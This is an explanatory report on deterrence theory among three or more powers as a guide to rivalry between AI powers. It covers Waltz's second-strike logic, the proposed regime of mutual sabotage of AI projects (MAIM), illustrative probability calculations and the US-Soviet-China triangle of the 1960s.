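# Nuclear deterrence among three or more powers as a template for several AI powers

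## What nuclear deterrence means and who the AI powers are

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Strategists developed most of the theory during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all the weapons and each was the other's main enemy. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and a smaller body of work examines how deterrence behaves among three or more nuclear powers. Several governments have, or may soon have, access to artificial intelligence that could shift the balance of power between them, and writers on AI policy often draw on the nuclear precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so. Much of the strategic material in them comes from the two-sided Cold War. If several states end up with powerful AI, the theory of deterrence among three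 or more powers might be a better guide, or the nuclear comparison might not hold at all.

### Threats, capability and credibility

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Waltz (1981) distinguishes deterrence from defence. A state defends itself by using fortifications and troops to make an attack hard to carry through. It deters by threatening a punishment that would more than cancel the attacker's gains, even though the attack remains feasible. The two often go together in practice, but a purely deterrent force cannot stop a single incoming missile, and a purely defensive one, such as the French Maginot Line, cannot punish an attacker.

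A deterrent threat needs capability (the weapons must work and get through) and credibility (the other side must believe that someone would use them). Credibility is harder to establish because retaliation cannot restore a country's destroyed cities, so an attacker might gamble that the victim will not retaliate. Waltz replies that people fighting for their own territory usually have a stronger will than people trying to annex it, and that few governments will run a large risk for a small gain. Deterrence can work as long as the attacker cannot rule out retaliation.

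That reply is weaker when the threat is meant to protect another country's territory. Extended deterrence means deterring attacks on an ally, and it requires the protector to risk its own cities for another country's. The United States backs its promise to NATO partly by stationing nuclear weapons abroad. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the arsenal survey in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the United States keeps 100 to 120 bombs at air bases in several European member states. The mutual defence agreement that Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed in September 2025 is less clear. Pakistan's defence minister suggested afterwards that the country's nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis, but news reports also have him saying that nuclear weapons were not on the pact's radar, so an adversary has to guess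 whether the pact includes nuclear protection.

### Why secure retaliation removes the gain from striking first

In a hypothetical example, two states, A and B, have 100 missiles each. Each missile carries several warheads, so an attacker can target the other side's whole force and still hold some missiles back. Leaders on both sides would consider 20 missiles landing on their cities a loss that no victory could make up for.

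Suppose states A and B each keep 100 missiles at fixed sites that the other has mapped, and a surprise attack would destroy 95 of them. Strategists use the term counterforce for targeting weapons and command systems instead of cities. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's means of retaliation before the rival can use them. If A strikes first, B has five missiles left, and A suffers badly but survives. If A waits and B strikes first, B can ruin A with the missiles it held back. If A's leaders consider ruin ten times as bad as five hits, striking first has the smaller expected loss once they put the chance of an attack by B above one in ten. B's leaders can make the same calculation, and because A's leaders know this, they raise their estimate further. War can therefore start even if neither side wants it. Waltz describes the same danger, saying that when both forces are vulnerable,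 each side has a strong incentive to attack, if only for fear that the other will.

If the missiles are now put on trucks that keep moving, an attack finds and destroys only 70. Thirty survive, which is more than 20, so each state has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike. Striking first means certain ruin for A, while waiting means ruin only if B attacks, and B faces the same choice. Striking first is therefore never better than waiting, however likely A's leaders think an attack by B is. This condition, in which no state gains by striking first during a crisis, is called crisis stability.

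Arms-race stability is the corresponding condition for peacetime, in which no state gains security by building up its forces. The trucks provide this too, at least between two states. A could double its arsenal and still not find the missiles it failed to find before, so B would not need to build more. Waltz contrasts missiles with battleships. The British *Dreadnought* of 1906 made older battleships obsolete because battleships fight one another, whereas a better missile on one side leaves the other side's missiles as useful as they were. He allowed one exception, a breakthrough in missile defence. In the example, a shield that stopped 15 of B's 30 surviving missiles would leave too few to ruin A, so B would have to build more. Such a defence is now a policy goal, whether or not it can be built. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists the American "Golden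 Dome" missile-defence plan of January 2025 among the signs that nuclear states are investing in deterrence over cooperation.

Secure retaliation does not remove every motive for attack. Waltz distinguishes pre-emption, which means striking a rival whose attack seems imminent, from prevention, which means striking a rival that is still weak but getting stronger. Before a state finishes building its first secure force, an established nuclear power may be tempted to strike it. Writing about AI has adopted the preventive motive most directly. Under a proposed regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

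### What a third power changes

Add a third state, C, as strong as A. B's trucks still pass the test against either of them alone. But suppose A and C attack together, and each independently finds 70 per cent of B's missiles. A given missile escapes both searches with probability 0.3 × 0.3, so about nine of the 100 survive. B needs 20 to ruin one attacker and 40 to ruin both. More generally, if B has N missiles, A would destroy a share p of them, C would destroy a share q, and ruining the two attackers takes D_A and D_C missiles, B can punish both only if

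N(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ D_A + D_C.

With the figures above, B would need about 445 missiles instead of 100, assuming A and C search independently. If A and C use the same methods and find the same trucks, 30 of the original 100 missiles survive, enough to ruin one of them but not both.

B can also be vulnerable when A and C don't conspire. If A attacks alone and B uses 20 of its 30 surviving weapons to retaliate, the 10 left are too few to deter C, which can then make demands of B. B's leaders might foresee this and not retaliate against A, and A might expect them not to.

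The three states together are therefore unstable at 100 missiles, even though each pair was stable. A and C can make the same calculation about the pairs that might form against them, so all three have a reason to build more. In the example the race stops at about 445 missiles each, because extra missiles do not help anyone find trucks. Real governments have no such stopping point, since they cannot be sure how well a rival searches or who will side with whom. However, A and C would need to trust each other to attack together, because a state that has fired much of its arsenal at B has less left if its partner turns on it.

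Waltz argues that with three or more powers, alliances stay fluid, nobody can estimate the balance of forces with confidence, and the resulting miscalculations cause wars. His own example of an attack launched for security involves three powers. Germany before 1914 had enemies on both sides, so its safety depended on speed, and its Schlieffen Plan called for defeating France before Russia could mobilise.

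He nevertheless holds that secure retaliation deters however many states have it. In a later version of the argument, quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he writes that "any state will be deterred by another state's second-strike forces", and that comparing the size of forces becomes pointless if no state can launch a disarming attack with high confidence. A small force then deters as well as a large one. This is the argument for minimum deterrence, in which a state relies on a small force able to inflict unacceptable damage and does not seek parity.

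The argument depends mostly on the condition that no state can launch a disarming attack. In a world of three, the condition becomes that no state and no pair of states can, which is much harder for a small arsenal to meet. Waltz's claim that nuclear forces "do not add up" is about middle-sized states that hope to equal a superpower by pooling their weapons. He thinks they would fail because technology matters more than numbers and because no state will let another make a decision that could amount to suicide. These reasons don't show that the counterforce of two great powers would fail to add up against a third. In 1981 Waltz could set that case aside because he expected the world to stay bipolar.

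The best-known opponent of Waltz's view is Scott Sagan, who argues in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate between the two, that more nuclear states will make the world less stable. A 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk observed that the debate is unfair because Sagan has to be right only once. The number of states matters to this objection even if every arsenal is secure. Two states form one pair, three form three, and nine form 36. Most of those 36 pairs are not rivals, but each pair that is adds another relationship in which deterrence can fail.

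Morton Kaplan described the extreme case in a 1957 book on international systems and called it the "unit veto" system. *Theoretical systems and political realities*, Boulding's review of the book, summarises it as a world whose weapons let any state, however small and weak, destroy any other before being destroyed itself. Alliances would hardly matter there, since each state could block every other on its own. Boulding, an economist, thought that no such system had ever existed between nations and compared it to the Wild West, where the Colt revolver made everyone equal. But a gunfighter who draws first may survive, because a dead opponent can't fire back. As in the two-state example, whether a unit veto keeps the peace depends on whether a state that has been attacked can still retaliate.

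### Nine arsenals

The present distribution of warheads does not resemble a unit veto. The warhead estimates are Kristensen and Korda's for January 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The total inventory is the military stockpile plus retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
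| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

These are careful estimates of what governments hide. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally at the Federation of American Scientists, matches these estimates for every state's 2026 stockpile, but it is not an independent check because the same researchers produced both. Some governments are also making less information public. France announced in early 2026 that it would stop disclosing the size of its arsenal. Russia and the United States stopped exchanging public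 data on their deployed strategic weapons in 2023, about three years before the expiry of New START, the treaty that required the exchange.

China's row matters most for a theory of deterrence among three powers. Litwak, in *Tripolar Instability*, sees China becoming a peer of the other two and a less stable tripolar order replacing the bipolar one. Perry World House also writes of three nuclear peers. But Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, find no evidence that the build-up will bring China level with the United States. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), that would still be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile. Nearly all Chinese warheads are also probably stored apart from their launchers.

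Whether China counts as a peer depends on how "peer" is defined. China is not a peer in number of nuclear weapons, but in Waltz's terms it does not have to be, because 30 surviving missiles can matter more than 3,000 extra ones. A stockpile table does not show how many weapons would survive an attack by a particular adversary.

### The AI powers in late 2026

In this report, an AI power is a state whose firms, or developers on its territory, can build or nearly build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. AI has no obvious equivalent to a warhead count, so comparisons rely on the inputs to AI systems and on who sells them. In a paper on trends up to early 2026, Chatham House, a London policy institute, puts the United States and China firmly in the lead, with most of the research, investment, computing power, talent, patents and new products in those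 two markets. Perry World House, writing later that year, also treats China as a global leader in AI alongside the United States.

The United States outspends China on AI. The large US cloud companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, according to Chatham House. The institute divides the contest between the two countries into three races: to build the most advanced systems, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. It judges China better placed in the last two than in the first.

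Everyone else is well behind. The European Union, Israel, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine are developing their own AI industries with civilian and military uses, according to Chatham House. Some of these could be called middle AI powers, meaning states with real AI capacity that cannot match the leaders alone. A lively defence-technology sector is evidence that a state has AI capacity, but not that it is close to the frontier.

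The leading nuclear powers are therefore not the same as the leading AI powers. Russia has the world's largest nuclear stockpile but is not one of the two leading AI powers. Frontier AI in late 2026 looks more like the Cold War than a contest among three powers, and the case for a theory of many powers rests partly on what happens next. Chatham House thinks the field may become multipolar as governments grow wary of relying on foreign suppliers and spend more on defence. A fall in AI company valuations could have the same effect by shifting attention to cheaper open-source models. Chatham House admits that this is speculative. The forecast is also mainly about markets, and many countries could sell useful AI while no more than two have the kind that frightens a rival government.

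Waltz argues that once a state has a small, secure nuclear force, falling behind its rivals no longer matters. Nobody has shown that AI has a similar threshold. The MAIM proposal, as Hatz describes it, addresses the danger that one state will try to dominate the others with future superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a lead in superintelligence could be decisive, a middle AI power could not rely on a minimum deterrent made of AI and would have to threaten its rivals with something else.

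Nuclear weapons and frontier AI also differ in who controls them. Waltz agreed with Charles de Gaulle that only a national authority can be trusted with the decision to use nuclear weapons, and governments built their arsenals on that principle. Frontier AI is instead built by firms, and Hatz lists the role of non-state developers among the standard objections to the nuclear analogy, along with AI being digital, hard to detect and useful for almost everything. The distinction between firm and state is weakening, especially in the United States, where Chatham House notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Microsoft have all sought defence contracts. However, a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that the distinction remains. A government that wants to deter an American AI project would have to threaten Washington, which may have only partial control over the company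 doing the work.

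## Deterrence by sabotage: mutual assured AI malfunction with more than two states

Mutual assured AI malfunction rests on the possibility that a foreign government could disable an American company's data centres, whether or not Washington controlled the company. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies AI companies with training data. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which both superpowers had a second-strike capability.

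Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can involve more than two states, though commentators usually discuss it as a contest between the United States and China. A developer can expect to lose its project to sabotage if any rival finds the project unacceptable, so the outcome depends on how many rivals are watching and what each expects the others to do.

### Why states would sabotage an AI project

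*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument while answering its critics. A state with sole access to AI that outperforms human scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might find a way to disarm its nuclear rivals. No promise of peaceful use would reassure those rivals; the paper gives the example of an American promise to Russia.

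*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the danger will come from an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. A small lead could then grow until no rival could catch up. The developer might also lose control of the resulting systems, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect the developer to keep control or lose it.

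Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the first state to reach superintelligence would dominate the rest. They point out that China stayed about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. They add that China could probably steal an American model, and that a nuclear power could protect its forces well enough to keep a second-strike capability. A commenter on the article agrees that the gap between rivals is what matters, but says a few months could mean a very large gap in capability during recursive self-improvement.

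A government that felt threatened would start with espionage. If it disliked what it found, it could try covert cyber operations to spoil the training of a new system. Physical sabotage comes next, and then open strikes on data centres or their power supply. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney extends this escalation ladder to nuclear use and thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it. A state that starts with the mildest step shows its rival what it won't tolerate and leaves time to negotiate.

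Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will behave roughly like this whether or not anyone plans it, and that planning would make it safer. They want governments to discuss which projects they would find intolerable and to agree on an order of escalation. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and not hardened in ways that look like preparation for a race. Governments should accept verification, such as checks on where AI chips are or inspections that use AI. The proposal's supporters worry about hardening for the same reason that nuclear strategists worry about missile defence. If a state's projects were immune to sabotage, its rivals could no longer use the threat of sabotage to restrain it.

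Deliberate vulnerability is harder to manage with several rivals. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to a race should want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Foreign governments could then see what the companies were doing, and would have less need for missiles to stop it. But a weakness that Chinese agencies can use is also open to Russian or North Korean agencies, and any of them might use it to steal the system instead of disabling it.

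### Prevention instead of punishment

Nuclear powers threaten punishment, whereas a state under MAIM threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emption. In Waltz's terms, most such action would be prevention, because no attack is imminent.

Wildeford and Delaney name seven conditions that made MAD work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's retaliatory force survives, and its retaliation almost certainly gets through. Nuclear weapons do not escape their owners' control, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks the obvious line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding, and they doubt that it meets the other three conditions.

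Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are standards for retaliation. A saboteur acts first, so it does not need a force that can survive an attack. Fear of sabotage can also restrain a developer even if nobody could prove who was responsible. This is a fair answer on survival and attribution, but not on visibility or the missing line, where prevention requires more than retaliation does. A government that retaliates knows an attack has taken place, whereas a saboteur has to judge what a project would become if left alone.

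The target of prevention also has less to lose. A developer loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it might as well try. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, made this objection in a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the AI race, shows how much this matters. In a nuclear stand-off, a first strike pays only if the value of winning is greater than

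(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is one in ten, the prize has to be worth more than 910. The formula also fits MAIM, although the paper does not use it this way, if π becomes the chance that an AI project survives sabotage and I becomes the money spent on it. When sabotage costs the developer its investment and nothing else, D is zero and the attempt pays for any prize above 10. To deter a developer that values superintelligence at 910, saboteurs would have to cut the project's chance of survival to about one in a thousand.

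Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats tied to an intelligence recursion might steer the state towards safer methods, and protecting its data centres would take money and time. If it hardened them anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions. These are real benefits, but they amount to slowing a rival down, which falls short of deterring it. A saboteur could make D larger by threatening damage beyond the project, but this would increase the risk of war.

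*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also explains why a state that is behind might prefer sabotage to waiting. It models a leader and a follower racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. If the leader reaches AGI and keeps control of it, it dominates the follower completely. If the leader loses control, both are ruined. The follower can't retaliate after either outcome, so it can only act beforehand.

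### How the number of rivals changes the odds

The following two illustrative calculations use invented inputs and do not come from the literature on MAIM. They isolate the effect of having more states watch the same project.

The first concerns false alarms. Suppose a project is harmless, but each rival has a probability p of mistaking it for a bid for superintelligence and attacking. If n rivals judge independently, all of them get it right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one attacks is

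1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one needless attack is 5 per cent with one rival, 9.8 per cent with two and 18.5 per cent with four. To keep the chance at 5 per cent with four rivals, each would have to err only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

The second calculation concerns a project that is dangerous and that every rival knows is dangerous. Each rival gains v if somebody stops it. The state that acts also loses c, which includes the harm from retaliation and the risk of war, while the others lose nothing. Because c is smaller than v, each would rather act than let the project succeed, but would prefer that another state did it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

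If the rivals cannot coordinate, each acts with some probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting. Let q be the chance that a given rival does nothing. A rival that acts gets v − c. One that waits gets v unless all n − 1 others also wait, which is worth v(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. These are equal when q^(n−1) = c/v. The chance that all n do nothing is q^n, so for two or more rivals the chance that somebody acts is

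1 − (c/v)^(n/(n−1)).

If c is a quarter of v, each of two rivals acts 75 per cent of the time, and at least one acts 94 per cent of the time. With five rivals, the chance that at least one acts falls to 82 per cent, because the extra states make each rival so reluctant that it acts only 29 per cent of the time.

| Rivals | Someone attacks a harmless project (p = 5%) | Someone acts against a dangerous one (c/v = 0.25) |
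|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 94% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 88% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 84% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 82% |

Both columns get worse for deterrence from top to bottom. Extra rivals make an attack on a harmless project more likely, because one mistaken state is enough to start it, and an attack on a dangerous project less likely, because several well-informed states can each leave the job to another.

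The two effects can partly offset each other. A state that wrongly believes a project is dangerous may also assume that everyone else has noticed and wait for them to act. With four rivals and the same costs, each would then act on only 37 per cent of its mistakes, and the chance of a needless attack would drop from 18.5 per cent to about 7 per cent. The errors may also be correlated, because four allies that share intelligence might all make the same mistake. That would bring the chance of a false alarm back towards 5 per cent.

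In the second calculation, what a state stands to lose by acting matters more than the number of rivals. If acting means a serious risk of nuclear war, so that c is 80 per cent of v, the chance that at least one rival acts is only 36 per cent with two rivals and 24 per cent with five.

Real rivals also have different incentives. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states with weak AI programmes might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' systems. A state in that position is less likely to wait for another state to act. But if Russia disabled the leading American project, China might take the lead and pose the same danger, so Russia would have to be ready to sabotage both. With only two states, the saboteur does not have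 this problem, because disabling the leader leaves nobody ahead of it.

### What rivals can observe

The 5 per cent in the example would be optimistic if governments judge foreign AI projects poorly. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that they do. Satellites and trade data can help a government estimate a rival's chips, data centres and computing power, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having used far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

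Arnold considers both false alarms and missed threats. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. Or American intelligence might miss a new model design and fail to act in time. A missed threat could be fatal, so a frightened government has a reason to accept more false alarms. If each side expects the other to reason this way, both are under pressure to attack early. The two vulnerable missile forces face the same problem, but with AI neither side can be sure there is anything to attack.

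Progress might also come too fast for spies to follow, and they would have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some at several sites. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also bring back the knowledge needed to build it first, so the rival has grounds to treat monitoring as theft. A government that fears sabotage also has an incentive to spread false information about its progress.

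Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that existing tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments with the same information may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both may enter a confrontation expecting to win. Either may also have suffered a covert cyberattack without noticing. A third party could make these problems worse by spreading propaganda to make the other two misjudge each other.

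A real bid for dominance is less likely to go unnoticed when more rivals are watching. If each rival has a 40 per cent chance of missing it, and they miss it independently, two rivals both miss it 16 per cent of the time and four all miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But false alarms also become more likely, because the number of judgements rises quickly. Five states with one harmless project each, all watching one another, make 20 judgements. If each judgement has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

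Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they say the risk comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are probably right about the source. Their remedy is transparency, backed by the threat of sabotage against anyone who breaks an agreement. Among several states, transparency helps only those with access. If the United States and China inspected each other's data centres, each could become less likely to misjudge the other, but a Russian government outside the arrangement would be no better informed and might wonder what the other two were building together.

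### Where the threshold lies

Even with perfect information, a government would not know when to act, because a developer can add a little computing power at a time and run slightly larger projects without any single step looking like an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem. They also observe that most people regard training an AI system as a normal commercial activity and bombing a data centre as an outrage. A government that acted on MAIM's logic would first have to overturn both attitudes.

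The proposal's main candidate for a threshold is the intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this would clearly justify disruption. They distinguish it from the AI-assisted research that companies already do, but the boundary may be difficult to find in practice. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

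Timing is another weakness. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so rivals would notice it too late to respond. The paper says MAIM assumes that governments can monitor for some level of progress and interrupt it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the interval between a recursion and superintelligence at months to years. If those projections are wrong, they say, verification would let states commit to earlier thresholds with more margin.

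They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Their pilots do not know exactly what would get them shot down, but they would probably be bolder if they knew that nothing would.

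These examples show that vagueness can work when a developer has only one threshold to guess. A developer facing several rivals has to estimate each rival's threshold and stay below the lowest. Suppose, again as an invented illustration, that the thresholds are spread evenly and independently between 0 (no AI research at all) and 1 (superintelligence). The lowest of n thresholds is then on average 1/(n + 1), so the developer can expect to get halfway with one rival but only a fifth of the way with four. The most fearful state sets the limit for everyone, at least if it can carry out its threat. Middle AI powers that declared their own thresholds would tighten the limit further.

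A developer has little reason to respect a limit that low. It might decide that some state will object whatever it does and stop trying to satisfy all of them. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend multilateral talks to clarify the thresholds, but such talks would also have to bring the thresholds closer together.

### Whether sabotage would work, and how it might escalate

Supporters and critics disagree about how much damage sabotage could do. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to move underground easily. Most companies have weak security, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links that a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and effort away from the race.

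Wildeford and Delaney reply that a company can rebuild a data centre or move its work to another one, and that training may come to depend less on any single site. A determined government might eventually put its most important project underground. If cyberattacks stopped working before strikes did, a worried rival would have to choose between doing nothing and an open act of war.

Open attacks risk nuclear retaliation. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than face that danger, so states can be deterred from carrying out the sabotage that MAIM threatens. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could also refuse to accept MAIM, by hardening its projects and committing in advance to massive retaliation.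 They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM regime without agreed thresholds.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Policymakers who consider superintelligence science fiction are even less likely to do so. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think this is especially likely if the rival's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The threat would then be most credible when there was least time to negotiate.

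Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work between the United States and China. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI development by at least six months. He gives another 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives roughly a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its authors predict. These are one analyst's guesses, as he makes clear, but the prediction depends on all three steps.

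His first two figures imply a 42 per cent chance of serious Chinese sabotage. If a second rival had the same odds and decided independently, the chance of serious sabotage by at least one of them would be 66 per cent. The chance may be lower, because each might wait for the other to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

Backing down would also become harder. Delaney thinks China could make it easier for Washington to slow down by restraining its own projects in return. Russia has much less frontier AI to restrain, so it could demand an American slowdown but could not offer an equivalent one. An agreement that satisfied China might leave Russia facing two advanced AI powers developing their systems together, which is close to the outcome Delaney describes as the aim of MAIM.

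The attacker may also be unknown. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a developer may fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, but after an attack the victim's government will still want to know whom to hold responsible. If it has only one serious rival, the obvious suspect may be guilty, but with four rivals it could retaliate against the wrong one.

### Restraint among more than two states

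MAIM might still be better than an unrestricted race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who want their country to race. They rank the outcomes for a state from best to worst: racing alone, neither state racing, both racing, and holding back while the other races. This ranking creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state should race whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did.

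Credible sabotage could change that ranking. If racing alone would probably get a state's project sabotaged, the state may prefer that neither side race. Its best response to a rival that holds back is then to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing for other reasons. They think it greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and may not let even the winner dominate. They favor cooperation instead, "perhaps" alongside carefully designed deterrence. They also count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, particularly when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

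Formal models of these choices have so far offered little help with three or more states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) calculates how damaging a race would have to be before pausing became the self-interested choice, but it models only two states, each of which either races or pauses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also has only two players, a leader and a follower. Neither model can represent one state racing while two others hold back, each waiting for the other to stop the racing state. That situation combines the prisoner's dilemma with the volunteer's dilemma, and it could defeat a threat of sabotage that works between two states.

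One remedy would be to take the decision away from individual states. According to MIRI, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a treaty would give its members a common threshold and could spread the burden of enforcement. It could also require at least two states to agree before any attack. In the earlier example with four rivals, the chance that at least two independently misjudge the same harmless project is 1.4 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for at least one. But this rule would also make it easier to miss a real danger, and a government that believed its survival was at stake might attack without waiting for another state to agree.

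Two of the RAND critics have proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. Their plan includes a more resilient AI industry and better means of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

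Resilience is attractive when a state has many rivals, because the state can prepare for a shock without knowing which rival will cause it. But resilience conflicts with MAIM, because an AI industry that can recover quickly from an accident or an attack can also recover quickly from sabotage. A state that relies on sabotage for its safety may see these preparations as the start of a race.

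## The United States, the Soviet Union and China, 1963–1972: shifting alignments in a triangle

Governments considered sabotaging a rival's strategic programme long before anyone proposed doing this to AI programmes. In 1963 the United States asked the Soviet Union about stopping China's nuclear programme, by force if necessary. In 1969 a Soviet official asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. Neither country attacked, and by 1972 the United States was on better terms with both China and the Soviet Union than they were with each other. Political scientists call this a strategic triangle, in which relations between any two powers depend on each one's relations with the third.

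### Washington asks Moscow, 1963–64

China began its weapons programme in 1955 with Soviet help, which Moscow began to withdraw in 1959. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the American response from declassified records. President Kennedy expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s. In January 1963 his adviser Averell Harriman suggested that the two superpowers could together compel China to stop its programme, and could threaten to destroy its facilities.

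The Joint Chiefs of Staff studied the options that April. Their list ranged from propaganda and blockade to an invasion by the Taiwan-based Chinese Nationalists, air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memo, thought overt force was unrealistic because China might not keep a promise made under duress, and the United States would face retaliation and a wider war if it acted alone. He expected the same measures to work better with Moscow's approval, which might decide whether China escalated or gave in.

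Moscow would have wanted a concession in return for cooperating against China. Washington was planning a NATO missile fleet, the multilateral force, that would give West Germany and other allies a part in nuclear decisions. When Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised China with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, the ambassador complained about this force and refused to discuss China. Kennedy wondered about giving up the force, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it. Trading it for Soviet help against China would have denied West Germany its planned part in nuclear decisions.

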